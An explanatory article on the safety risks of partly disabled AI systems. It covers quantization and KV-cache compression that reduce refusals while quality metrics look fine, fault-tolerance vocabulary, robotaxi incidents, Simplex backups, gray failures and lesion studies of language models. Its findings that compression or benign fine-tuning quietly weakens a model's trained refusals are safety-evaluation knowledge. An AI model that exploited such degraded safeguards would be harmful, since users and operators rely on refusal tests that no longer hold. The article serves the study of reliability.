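# Safety risks of partially disabled or degraded AI systems

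## What it means for an AI system to be partly disabled

An AI system is partly disabled when it keeps running after losing some of its functions. Developers and operators can cause this when they compress a model to fit on a phone, delete knowledge they consider hazardous, cap the number of requests a customer may send, remove a tool, or return to an earlier version because an update causes problems. Each of these is a partial intervention, a deliberate change that removes or restricts some functions and leaves the rest in operation. Bugs and hardware faults can unintentionally have much the same effect. In either case, the system is in a degraded mode, which means it still runs but with reduced or altered function.

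A partly disabled AI system can be worse in some respects without being worse in all of them. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta with one billion parameters, with copies that had been quantized, meaning their numbers were stored in fewer bits to save space. One copy scored higher than the original on an automatic measure of text quality, yet the share of harmful requests it refused fell by 68 percentage points. An engineer who checked only whether the copy still wrote well would have approved it. This case is extreme, since most of the compressed copies in the study lost far less, and none of the models was large.

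### The layers of an AI system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) distinguishes an AI model from the AI system built around it. It gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Dividing a system into five layers is useful here because an intervention at one layer leaves the others nominally unchanged.

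| Layer | What it consists of | Partial interventions there |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that turn an input into an output | Deleting components (ablation), removing chosen knowledge (unlearning), quantization, further training |
| Serving software | The programs and chips that run the model for its users | Rate limits, a compressed working memory, a lower default for how long the model reasons |
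| Safeguards | Trained refusals, filters, monitors, permission checks | Loosening or bypassing a filter, running without a monitor |
| Tools and permissions | Search, code execution, file access, payments, and the rules for their use | Withdrawing a tool, cutting access to read-only |
| People and dependent services | Users, human reviewers, other software that consumes the output | Moving some users to a fallback (a substitute mechanism), dropping a review step |

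A rollback, the return to an earlier version, can span several rows of the table because it may replace the weights, the serving software and the filters together, or only some of them. If it stops halfway, it leaves a mixed-version fleet, in which servers that should be identical run different versions.

The safeguards row also combines two kinds of safeguard. Filters and monitors are separate programs, but a model's trained refusals are in its weights, mixed in with everything else it has learned. Someone who alters the weights to save memory may therefore remove a safeguard without changing anything labelled as one.

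Safety behavior can also degrade without any change to the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) compressed only the key-value cache, where serving software keeps intermediate results for the text so far. Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, then complied with about 15 percent of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Its perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3 percent, so an operator watching perplexity would have had no reason to look further. The layers therefore help identify where somebody intervened but do not reliably predict where the effects will appear.

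### Inside the model

Several of these interventions act on parts of the model itself. A language model is a neural network, which is made up of a very large number of connected simple calculating units called neurons. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron's output affects the next. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights to improve the model's output.

The neurons are arranged in successive layers ("layer" has a narrower meaning here than in the table above), and each layer turns the output of the previous one into a more abstract representation. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, the layers also contain attention heads. For each piece of text, a head identifies which other pieces are relevant and brings in information from them. One head might, for instance, link a pronoun to the name it refers to. These functions emerge in training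 and are not assigned by anyone, so an engineer cannot look up which neurons or heads hold a given skill and remove exactly those.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to suit it to a task or change how it responds. One use is teaching models to decline dangerous requests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing different models, or two versions of one model, on equal terms. When the tasks are harmful requests, the usual score is the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines.

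### Fault, error and failure

The standard reference for the engineering vocabulary of partial breakdown is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. It defines a failure as the event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault is dormant until it produces an error.

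In the compressed Llama model, the fault is the rounding of the weights. Suppose a user asks for a recipe. The rounding alters many numbers inside the model, which is an error, but the reply is still sound. If another user asks for help with a crime and the same rounding makes the model comply instead of refusing, the error becomes a failure when the reply is sent. Avižienis and colleagues define one system's failure as an external fault for any system that relies on it, so the chain continues if a second program passes that reply to a customer unread. They call the extent of this reliance "dependence" and define "trust" as accepted dependence, even if the acceptance is unthinking.

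The term "degraded mode" comes from the same tradition. A system with several functions can lose one and still offer a subset of the services its users need. Its specification may list such modes (slow service, limited service, emergency service), and the system signals to its users when it has entered one. Engineers call it graceful degradation when the loss of function is planned in steps like these, each with known limits. The compressed Llama model was not in any specified mode, and its failures were what the taxonomy calls unsignaled, meaning that no detecting mechanism warned the user.

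The vocabulary applies to language models with one serious gap. "Correct service" presupposes a description of what the system should do, and no one has a complete description for a program that answers arbitrary questions. Avižienis and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem, allowing that a service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable because the specification is at fault. They also concede that some failures are open to dispute. For language models, benchmarks and refusal tests stand in for the missing specification. These tests only sample the behavior that matters, so their usefulness depends largely on whether the sample remains informative after someone changes the system.

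### Less capable, less safe, less predictable

People often describe a weakened system as "degraded" and leave it there. The word covers at least three different effects.

A system is less capable when it can perform fewer tasks or performs them less well. It is less safe when it is more likely to cause harm, through either misuse or malfunction. Refusal rates measure only part of this. A model that refused every request would score perfectly but be useless, and an agent that deletes the wrong files causes harm even when nobody asked it to do anything harmful.

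The third effect needs a stricter definition. A system has become less predictable when tests run before a change no longer predict its behavior afterward, apart from the change's intended effect. For example, if an operator removes web search, the system has become less predictable if it starts inventing search results, but not if it merely cannot search the web.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines predictability differently, as how well an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. This is a property of the agent at one moment, whereas the definition above concerns the evidence that its owners hold and whether that evidence still applies after a change. Based on a survey of practice in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control, the paper treats predictability as one of four dimensions of reliability,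 alongside consistency, robustness and safety. It treats all four as independent of raw capability, so a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits, and this conclusion also applies here.

The definition has two complications. First, forecasts are imperfect even for intact systems, so an intervention can only make an already imperfect forecast worse. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Second, a forecast may concern a rate or a single answer, and it is possible to predict one accurately but not the other, as one of the cases below illustrates.

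Each effect can occur without the other two. For example, a shop's chatbot loses only capability if it can no longer issue refunds, tells customers so, and hands those requests to a clerk. The rest of its behavior has not changed, so the old tests of that behavior still hold. Xu and colleagues measured a case close to this. When they compressed the working memory of LLaMA-3.1 to three bits, its text prediction deteriorated markedly, but fewer than 2 percent of its refusals turned into compliance. A refusal test cannot show whether the rest of the model's behavior stayed as forecast.

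A system can become less safe without becoming less capable or less predictable. If an operator switches off a filter that screens a model's output, the system becomes more dangerous, but the model is as capable as before. If the developer had already tested the model without the filter, it can use those results to predict quite accurately what users will now receive.

Most reported losses of safety are less clear-cut. *DataShield* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on harmless examples and then examined how they handled harmful requests. The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but they had become more likely to comply with the harmful ones. An ability had survived while the behavior built on it had weakened. Because the training examples were innocuous, anyone who tested the models beforehand would probably not have expected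 this change. By the definition above, these models and the compressed Llama model are all both less safe and less predictable.

Loss of predictability alone is the least intuitive of the three. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) described an early form of it, in which compressed models kept the same overall accuracy as their originals but individual answers flipped, some from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports that later work tracked such flips across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models.

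Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found the same pattern in refusals. Kaya gave each model the first words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and recorded whether it carried on. Copies stored at eight bits per weight predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals and complied at about the same overall rate. However, the copies differed from the originals in whether they complied with 3 to 10 percent of the requests, depending on the model. Randomness in text generation does not explain these differences, because the two original models that Kaya checked repeated their replies word for word when run again.

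In Kaya's view, any tiny disturbance can change the verdict when a reply is close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so the changed verdicts are not evidence that compression did harm. That seems right for someone forecasting the overall refusal rate. It is less reassuring for a company that tested two hundred specific requests, saw the model refuse them all, and assumed that a compressed copy would refuse the same two hundred.

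### Restriction and damage

A partial intervention is deliberate, so the operator can know who made the change and when, can usually reverse it, and can test it before anyone depends on the result. The operator has none of these advantages when the system is damaged unintentionally.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had both kinds. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted the company's denial that it ever reduced quality on purpose to cope with demand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) noted the difficulty of running one service across three hardware platforms.

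The following spring users complained again, this time about the coding agent Claude Code, and the problems were partly due to Anthropic's own decisions. On March 4, 2026 the company lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model worked. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the weights had not changed. In April Anthropic added an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt the quality of the code, and withdrew it four days later. A third change overlapped with these two, and Anthropic said the result looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". The company's own tests and internal use did not at first reproduce the problem.

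Nobody reported a loss of safety in either episode, so they are evidence only about predictability and detection. A server bug and a decision about defaults looked much the same to users, and the company had trouble recognizing its own deliberate change as the cause.

The second episode fits a category that Avižienis and colleagues use for faults that are deliberate but not malicious. Somebody makes a trade-off, often to preserve acceptable performance or to save money, and recognizes it as a fault only after the system has behaved unacceptably. Quantization fits this description because the engineer who compresses a model intends to save memory, and any loss of refusals is unintended. It would be odd to study the restriction and ignore the accompanying damage. Because a single intervention can have both deliberate and accidental effects, these labels suit particular effects better than whole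 changes.

The question is whether and when a system still running after a partial intervention is riskier than the same system left alone or switched off. Leaving it alone may not be harmless, since someone usually had a reason to intervene. A partial intervention can still make things worse if it removes safeguards but leaves the abilities they restrained. Switching the system off ends its outputs, but it also cuts off everyone who depends on them, and for some systems "off" is not a safe state. Keeping the system running after a partial intervention avoids that interruption, but users may continue to trust it because of tests that no longer apply.

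## How engineers design systems to lose function safely

Ideally, designers decide what a machine will do after losing a part well before it happens. Engineers have names for the main options but do not use them consistently. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed the automotive literature and found that many papers used terms such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" without defining them, while others gave conflicting definitions. They proposed a stricter set of definitions, which covers every term below except fail-silent.

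| Term | What the system does after a fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant | Delivers its specified function despite one or more specified faults | Computer memory that corrects flipped bits |
| Fail-safe | Stops its function and moves to a defined, safe condition | A stationary robot arm that halts |
| Fail-silent | Gives no output instead of a wrong one | A car's stability control that shuts itself down |
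| Fail-operational | Continues at full performance | Electronic steering with a second motor strong enough to work alone |
| Gracefully degrading ("fail-degraded" in the taxonomy) | Continues at reduced performance, within planned limits | A car engine in limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly |

Fault tolerance is the general term, and it covers only the faults that someone specified. A car that tolerates a failed sensor may still be unable to handle a wrong map. Fail-operational design is more demanding than graceful degradation because the faulty system must work well enough that the systems around it can continue operating normally.

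Stolte and colleagues leave out "fail-silent" because they doubt that a system can have no output at all. Silence from a continuously active system conveys information, and stability control usually lights a dashboard lamp when it shuts down. The idea is still useful for components, because a part that sends nothing is easier to work around than one that sends plausible but wrong values.

The same fault can have different labels at different levels of a machine. In a steer-by-wire car, electronics alone control the steering angle, and in the design Stolte and colleagues analyze, two motors share the work. If motor A develops a fault, it stops applying torque, so the motor itself is fail-safe. The effect on the steering depends on motor B. Suppose the car needs up to 100 units of torque in normal use and is still safe, at lower speed, with 60. The steering is fail-operational if motor B can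 supply 100 units, fail-degraded if it can supply 70, and fail-unsafe if it can supply only 40.

The taxonomy expresses this with a function o(f), where f is any combination of faults. The value is 1 if the system is safe and still performing its function, 0 if it is safe but has stopped performing it, and −1 otherwise. A system is fail-safe for f when o(f) = 0 and fail-unsafe when o(f) = −1. When o(f) = 1, the system is fail-operational if its available performance is at or above the normal level and fail-degraded if it is below.

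The label therefore applies to a combination of faults, not to a machine. One overlooked combination is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system, and Stolte and colleagues concede that knowing every combination is "challenging to say the least". A partial intervention can be described in the same way, as a combination of losses that somebody chose, possibly without working out the value of o(f).

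### Safe states and minimal risk conditions

These definitions all depend on the safe state, which Stolte and colleagues define as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The definition does not require the system to be switched off. They also cite the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's point that a safe state is a condition of the thing under control, not of the computer controlling it. For example, switching off a furnace's computer does not cool the furnace.

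Stopping is often safe for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, says it may not be safe for a robot that is balancing, a platform carrying a person, or a robot holding something hot or fragile. A two-legged robot that loses motor power can fall on someone nearby. Depending on what still works, the safer response may be to retreat under control, support the load, put it down, or stay active briefly to stabilize.

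All of these responses need power, sensing and some control. The survey therefore recommends that balance, load support and braking remain available locally if the network fails, and that the robot keep enough energy in reserve for recovery. This limits what an operator can safely disable, because a robot that loses the functions it needs to stop can no longer reach a safe state.

For driverless vehicles, the corresponding term is the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, 2026). The movement that brings the vehicle there, such as pulling over, is called a minimal risk maneuver.

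The term "minimal risk condition" sounds safer than its definition requires. A draft of one international standard treats a minimal risk condition as a safe state, while a technical report from the same standards body distinguishes the two. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, agree with the technical report, since the least risky option available may still be too risky. Stopping on the hard shoulder of a highway usually carries the least risk, but stopping in a traffic lane is not usually safe. Before the teleoperation paper, several of its researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. This was unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

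Regulations also give little guidance on what should happen after the stop. Kröger and Brettin listed nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to perform the maneuver, from a failed power supply to flash ice, and found no detailed rules for getting it moving again. A remote operator may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

### A car that moved and cars that waited

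On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) to the federal vehicle safety regulator, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and commanded the car to pull out of traffic, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary".

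Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the timing of the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again at 1.83 seconds. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

The maneuver was intended to reduce risk but increased it. A degraded mode then happened to limit the harm, although the software had not recognized that anyone was under the car. The trapped pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, a front wheel spun, and the software responded to the apparent loss of traction by slowing the car to a stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

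The investigation found no hardware or software malfunction, so the problem was a gap in the design. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company said that with the corrected software, the car would have stayed where it was. Koopman argues that after losing track of a pedestrian it had probably just hit, the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving.

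Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a roughly similar check for a different hazard, and it became a problem on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described cars stopped mid-ride in the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

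Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. A request that makes sense for one car becomes a problem when a single event makes hundreds of cars send it at once. Some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might need to free particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. This is difficult if the system treats each vehicle as independent.

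Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It also began giving the cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Waymo's fleet had the kind of pause for human judgment that the Cruise car needed, but the process could not handle the demand. Requiring a person's approval is therefore a safe default only if enough people are available for the number of machines that may need them at the same moment.

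Stopped cars have blocked the same city's streets since then. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and obstructed traffic for hours. In November, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that traffic had backed up behind several cars that could not get through flooded streets during a storm. Waymo paused the service again.

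### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller, which may perform very well but be impossible to verify, with one simple enough to verify, which may perform poorly. *GURU* (2026) credits the architecture to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally intended to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while a system was running. Researchers have since applied it to aircraft, spacecraft and machines that use deep learning.

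*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the three components: a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller that serves as the backup, and a decision module. In simplified form, they work as follows:

1. The high-performance controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module works out whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after that action.
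3. If it could, the action goes ahead.
4. If it could not, the module gives control to the backup.
5. Once the machine has recovered, the module returns control to the high-performance controller.

Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second and its backup controller can only brake, at 5 meters per second squared. The car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. If the decision module checks the distance to obstacles ten times a second, the car covers 2 meters between checks, so the module must switch to the backup as soon as an obstacle is less than 42 meters away. At 41 meters the car can still stop in time, but waiting for the next check would leave only 39 meters.

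In this example, the recoverable region, the set of conditions from which the backup can still succeed, is every position at least 40 meters from the obstacle. Most of the engineering difficulty is in finding this region and deriving a switching rule from it. The rule has to suit the particular machine, and it depends on assumptions. On an icy road that halves the braking force, the car needs 80 meters to stop, so the 42-meter rule would trigger the backup too late. A very cautious rule would trigger the backup when it isn't needed.

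The backup does not have to do everything the main controller does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A backup that can only stop the car is enough if stopping is safe, and its narrow job makes it easier to verify. It also helps that the backup is designed differently from the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that several copies of the same program give little protection against design faults, since each copy has the same ones.

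Simplex is probably the clearest example of a degraded mode that engineers can trust, but it needs an explicit boundary. *GURU* extends the pattern to teams of AI agents in engineering work, where validated software such as a solver can act as the verified tier and a set of rules determines whether the agents or the software are used. This is possible because an engineering calculation has limits to check against, whereas open-ended conversation has no obvious equivalent.

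### When the detectors see nothing wrong

A system can switch to a backup only if something detects that the backup is needed. A gray failure is a partial failure that affects a system's users but that the system's own failure detectors miss. In a 2017 paper on cloud computing, Huang and colleagues attributed such failures to differential observability, meaning that a failure is visible from one part of a system but not from another. For example, a server may respond promptly to a health check while customers wait minutes for a page to load.

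*Fail-slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 101 reports of hardware that still worked but ran far slower than it should. In one, a single network card built for a gigabit per second dropped to a kilobit per second, which severely slowed a cluster of 100 machines. A dead card might well have done less damage, since other machines usually stop waiting for a machine that is plainly dead.

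In one of their examples, a detector missed such a fault. Hadoop, which divides large computing jobs among many machines, can start a spare copy of any task that lags behind its peers. A machine with a slow network card held up every task that needed its data. Because these tasks were all equally slow, Hadoop started no spare copies. In an experiment with 30 machines, a single slow card cut the output from about 170 jobs an hour to one.

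Even a successful response to a fault can cause problems in other components. In another report, a cooling fan died and the remaining fans sped up to compensate. Their vibration slowed healthy disks nearby to kilobytes per second. In 17 percent of the reports that Gunawi and colleagues collected, engineers took months to detect the problem, and for about half of the reports the detection time is unknown. The researchers suggest making slow components stop completely where possible, but describe this as challenging.

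Users may notice a decline before the operator's own tests detect it, as happened with Claude Code in the spring of 2026. A slow network card is easier to identify because it has a rated speed to compare it with, and an AI system has no equivalent.

### The case against fallbacks

Detecting a failure is of limited use if the response to it also fails. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at Amazon, writes that the company almost never uses fallbacks, meaning different mechanisms to achieve the same result. His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds next to products. The database of shipping speeds could not keep up with the traffic, so engineers gave each web server a cache, a local store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly.

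This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up, taking down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses worldwide relied on the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

Gabrielson argues from cases like this that fallbacks are hard to test because the conditions that trigger them are hard to reproduce, especially when they involve many machines. A fallback can also fail, and it can widen the outage and lengthen the recovery. Its bugs may stay hidden for years, by which time the engineers who wrote it have forgotten how it works. He also argues that the cache was unnecessary if the database could handle the traffic, and that sending the database that traffic during an emergency was a bad plan if it could not.

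An earlier essay from an internal Amazon blog, *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), makes the same case with a smaller example. A program sends messages to another service and writes them to disk only when that service is down. When the program first needs to write to disk six months later, the disk may be nearly full or a configuration file may be missing. The essay recommends writing every message to disk before sending it. This is slower when the service is working, but it means the code needed in an emergency runs all the time.

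Amazon also suggests making the main path more reliable, returning an error and letting the calling program retry, or sending data to servers before they need it. If a second mechanism is essential, the service should use that mechanism continually so that its faults appear during normal operation.

In *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends that a component continue its core function when something it relies on is unavailable. For instance, a shop's landing page should still appear if the personalized recommendations are missing. AWS also says that engineers must test the emergency path, that this path should be much simpler than the normal one, and that fallback strategies are generally best avoided.

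The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because omitting the recommendations gives up a result, whereas querying the database directly tries to get the same result by a worse method. Omitting them adds no load and relies on nothing new. This distinction does not cover every case, because AWS also accepts slightly stale or alternative data, and providing it can require a second mechanism with its own faults.

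Gabrielson's argument is also strongest for web services, where returning an error is usually tolerable. A car at highway speed cannot return an error and wait for a retry. He grants that the physical world needs contingency plans, such as staff writing flight times on whiteboards when an airport's screens fail. Simplex avoids several of his objections because its backup is simple and verified and its decision module runs constantly. Those objections do apply to Waymo's confirmation requests because the people or systems answering them, like the database, had enough capacity for scattered problems but not for many at once.

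### How the number of modes grows

Testing every degraded mode in advance is reasonable when a system has three of them, but the number of modes can grow quickly. A system with ten functions that an operator can switch on or off independently has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, including 1,022 in which only some functions are on. Testing each state for an hour would take almost 43 days of continuous work. Each additional switch doubles the number of states, so 20 switches give more than a million.

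Engineers often reduce the number of states to test by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time. The ten-switch system then has 11 states, including the intact one, and allowing pairs of faults raises this to 56. The assumption is weakest when losses have a common cause, as in Amazon's outage. Engineers also have to consider transitions between states, because a system can fail during a transition even if it is safe before and after. Across all 1,024 states, flipping one switch at a time, in either direction, gives 10,240 possible transitions.

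Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, dealt with this problem at Trustly, a payments company. Trustly's main model estimates the risk of fraud from several groups of data, some of which come from banks whose systems may be down. The engineers trained substitute models that each do without a particular group. With three groups there are six possible substitutes, three that use two groups and three that use one. (The paper gives the general maximum as N factorial, which is also six for three groups, but the number of such subsets is 2ᴺ − 2. For ten groups that means 1,022 models, not 3.6 million.)

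Building a model for every combination would rarely be worth the upkeep, so the paper recommends keeping a small set and dropping any model that another can match. The engineers also measured how much worse each substitute performed. On a standard score for detecting rare events such as fraud, the largest gap between the main model and an ordinary substitute was about 9 percent. The gap was 58 percent for a last-resort model built into the payment software, but fewer than one in ten million transactions reached it.

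With these figures, Trustly can predict how well the degraded modes will perform from evidence about the weakened system itself, without extrapolating from the intact one. Polleti and colleagues argue that this is better than relying on a single model to cope with missing data, because nobody can predict how much that model's performance would drop. The advantage depends on knowing in advance which groups of data may disappear.

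If the ten functions do not affect one another, ten separate tests may be enough to cover all 1,024 combinations, because losing two functions just combines the effects of losing each one. When functions interact, it is safer to permit only a few declared modes and have the system shut down or stop in a planned way if it leaves them.

### Conditions for graceful degradation

Five conditions account for most of the difference between the designs that worked and those that did not.

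1. **The parts are separable.** Losing one must leave the others working as they did before. Spare parts do not guarantee this. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that several sensors may share a clock, a processor or a power supply, and Amazon's website and warehouses turned out to share a database.

2. **Engineers know what each part does.** Otherwise they cannot forecast what will be missing without it. The designer of a steering system can look up how much torque the second motor supplies, which is much harder to do for a component whose role emerged in training.

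3. **Something detects the loss in time.** Detection also has to trigger a response, and the two together must take less time than the hazard takes to become irreversible. The braking car has until 42 meters. An alarm that goes off at 30 meters is accurate and useless.

4. **The degraded mode has explicit limits, and someone has tested it within them.** The limits depend on what the system still has to do. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that a driverless car needs different remaining abilities if it is to continue its trip than if it only has to stop. A limit on numbers belongs here too, because a mode that works for one car may not work for a whole fleet.

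5. **The system can reach a safe state from where it is.** Brettin and colleagues would make this a condition of operating in the first place. In their proposal, a remotely driven vehicle may travel only where it could still carry out an adequate minimal risk maneuver if the connection failed. Kröger and Brettin suggest a similar rule for automated cars: a car that can drive a stretch of road perfectly well should stay off it if it would have nowhere acceptable to stop.

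## Removing components from a model

Researchers usually remove part of a language model to find out what that part does. In this procedure, called ablation, they delete or overwrite a component and infer its role from how the output changes. Developers also remove abilities through further training and prune components to make models smaller, but ablation experiments give the most direct evidence of how a model behaves with pieces missing.

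The component removed from a model can be a single weight, a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, a large set of neurons that processes each piece of text separately. The heads and feed-forward blocks add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Removing one component can therefore change the input to every component after it.

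### What takes the component's place

A transformer needs a value for every component's output, so ablating a component means replacing its output with another value. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 when a model reads a certain true statement, 2 when it reads a false version of it, and 3 on average over many statements. A researcher ablating the neuron on the true statement has three common options for replacing the 4.

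| Method | Replacement value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output over a reference set | 3 |
| Resample ablation | The component's output on another input, drawn at random | 2, if the draw is the false version |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classifies all three as total ablation. Adding random noise to the original 4 is only partial ablation, because some of the original signal can remain.

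The value used to replace a component's output affects the result of an ablation experiment. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), researchers regard setting the output to zero as more aggressive than setting it to its average in transformers. The component may never normally produce a zero, so later components receive inputs unlike those in training, and the model can fail even if the removed component was irrelevant to the task. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did significantly less damage than averages in image-recognition networks. No replacement value is neutral in every network, so some of the damage in any ablation experiment may come from the replacement value rather than the loss of the component.

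### Lesions in small models

The largest of the recent experiments borrows its method from neuropsychology, which has long studied aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five models of about one billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They zeroed weights directly, according to this formula:

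W̃ = W ⊙ M, where each M_ij is 1 with probability 1 − s and 0 with probability s

Here W is one of the model's weight matrices, M is a random mask of the same size, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and s is the severity of the lesion. At a severity of 0.25, a matrix with four million weights loses about a million of them. Roll and colleagues did not scale up the remaining weights to compensate, so on average the matrix's output shrinks to 1 − s times its original size.

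Each lesion affected one matrix in one layer, at a severity of 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. There were seven types of matrix, four in the attention mechanism and three in the feed-forward block. The 2,528 lesions produced 112,426 scored outputs. The prompts were simple, such as describing a happy childhood memory, repeating the word "catastrophe", or answering whether you cut grass with an axe. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each reply for 21 symptoms from a clinical test.

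At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 percent of replies after feed-forward lesions and 56.8 percent after attention lesions. These figures overstate the effect of the damage, because intact models have some of the same symptoms. On open-ended prompts, the average rate for repetition loops, stock phrases and wandering off topic was 33.4 percent in lesioned models and 32.3 percent in intact ones. The models always chose the most probable next word, which encourages loops.

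The types of symptom are more informative than the total. Feed-forward damage tended to produce vague, short or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, while attention damage had more effect on fluency and word forms. In one sample, a model with feed-forward damage called the object used for cutting a "kneec". In another, a model with attention damage interrupted its description of a park scene with "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request", although the prompt contained nothing objectionable.

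Averaged over all lesions, however, the two symptom profiles differed by only 3.73 percentage points, on a measure that combines the differences across all symptoms. The gap rose to 8.05 points when the lesion removed the whole matrix. When Roll and colleagues tried to identify the damaged mechanism from a single lesion's symptoms, they were right only about 55 to 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Knowing which type of part is missing therefore helps to predict the average symptoms over thousands of lesions but is of little help in predicting those of a single lesion.

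Models with instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, had 81 percent less symptom burden than their base versions, with a similar mix of symptoms. Some of this difference may reflect how the base models wrote before they were damaged, rather than resistance to damage gained from the training. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), a lesion study from October, reports that base models loop under this decoding setting even when intact.

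Model size seems to matter more. In a model with seven billion parameters, ablating a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and ablating pairs of components caused very few. Symptoms appeared when the researchers damaged several layers together. Zeroing a quarter of the weights in one type of feed-forward matrix across those layers produced repetition loops in 41 percent of replies, compared with 2 percent for the same damage to one type of attention matrix. These were small follow-up tests, not a repeat of the whole study. They suggest that a larger model can tolerate damage that would disturb a small one, but they do not show how much more it can tolerate.

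### Fluent errors and scrambled output

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* searched for a lesion that would make a language model produce speech like that of people with Broca's aphasia, which is halting and fragmented, or Wernicke's aphasia, which is fluent but makes little sense. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers. It also had a category for "model scrambles", such as stray brackets and endless loops, which no patient would produce.

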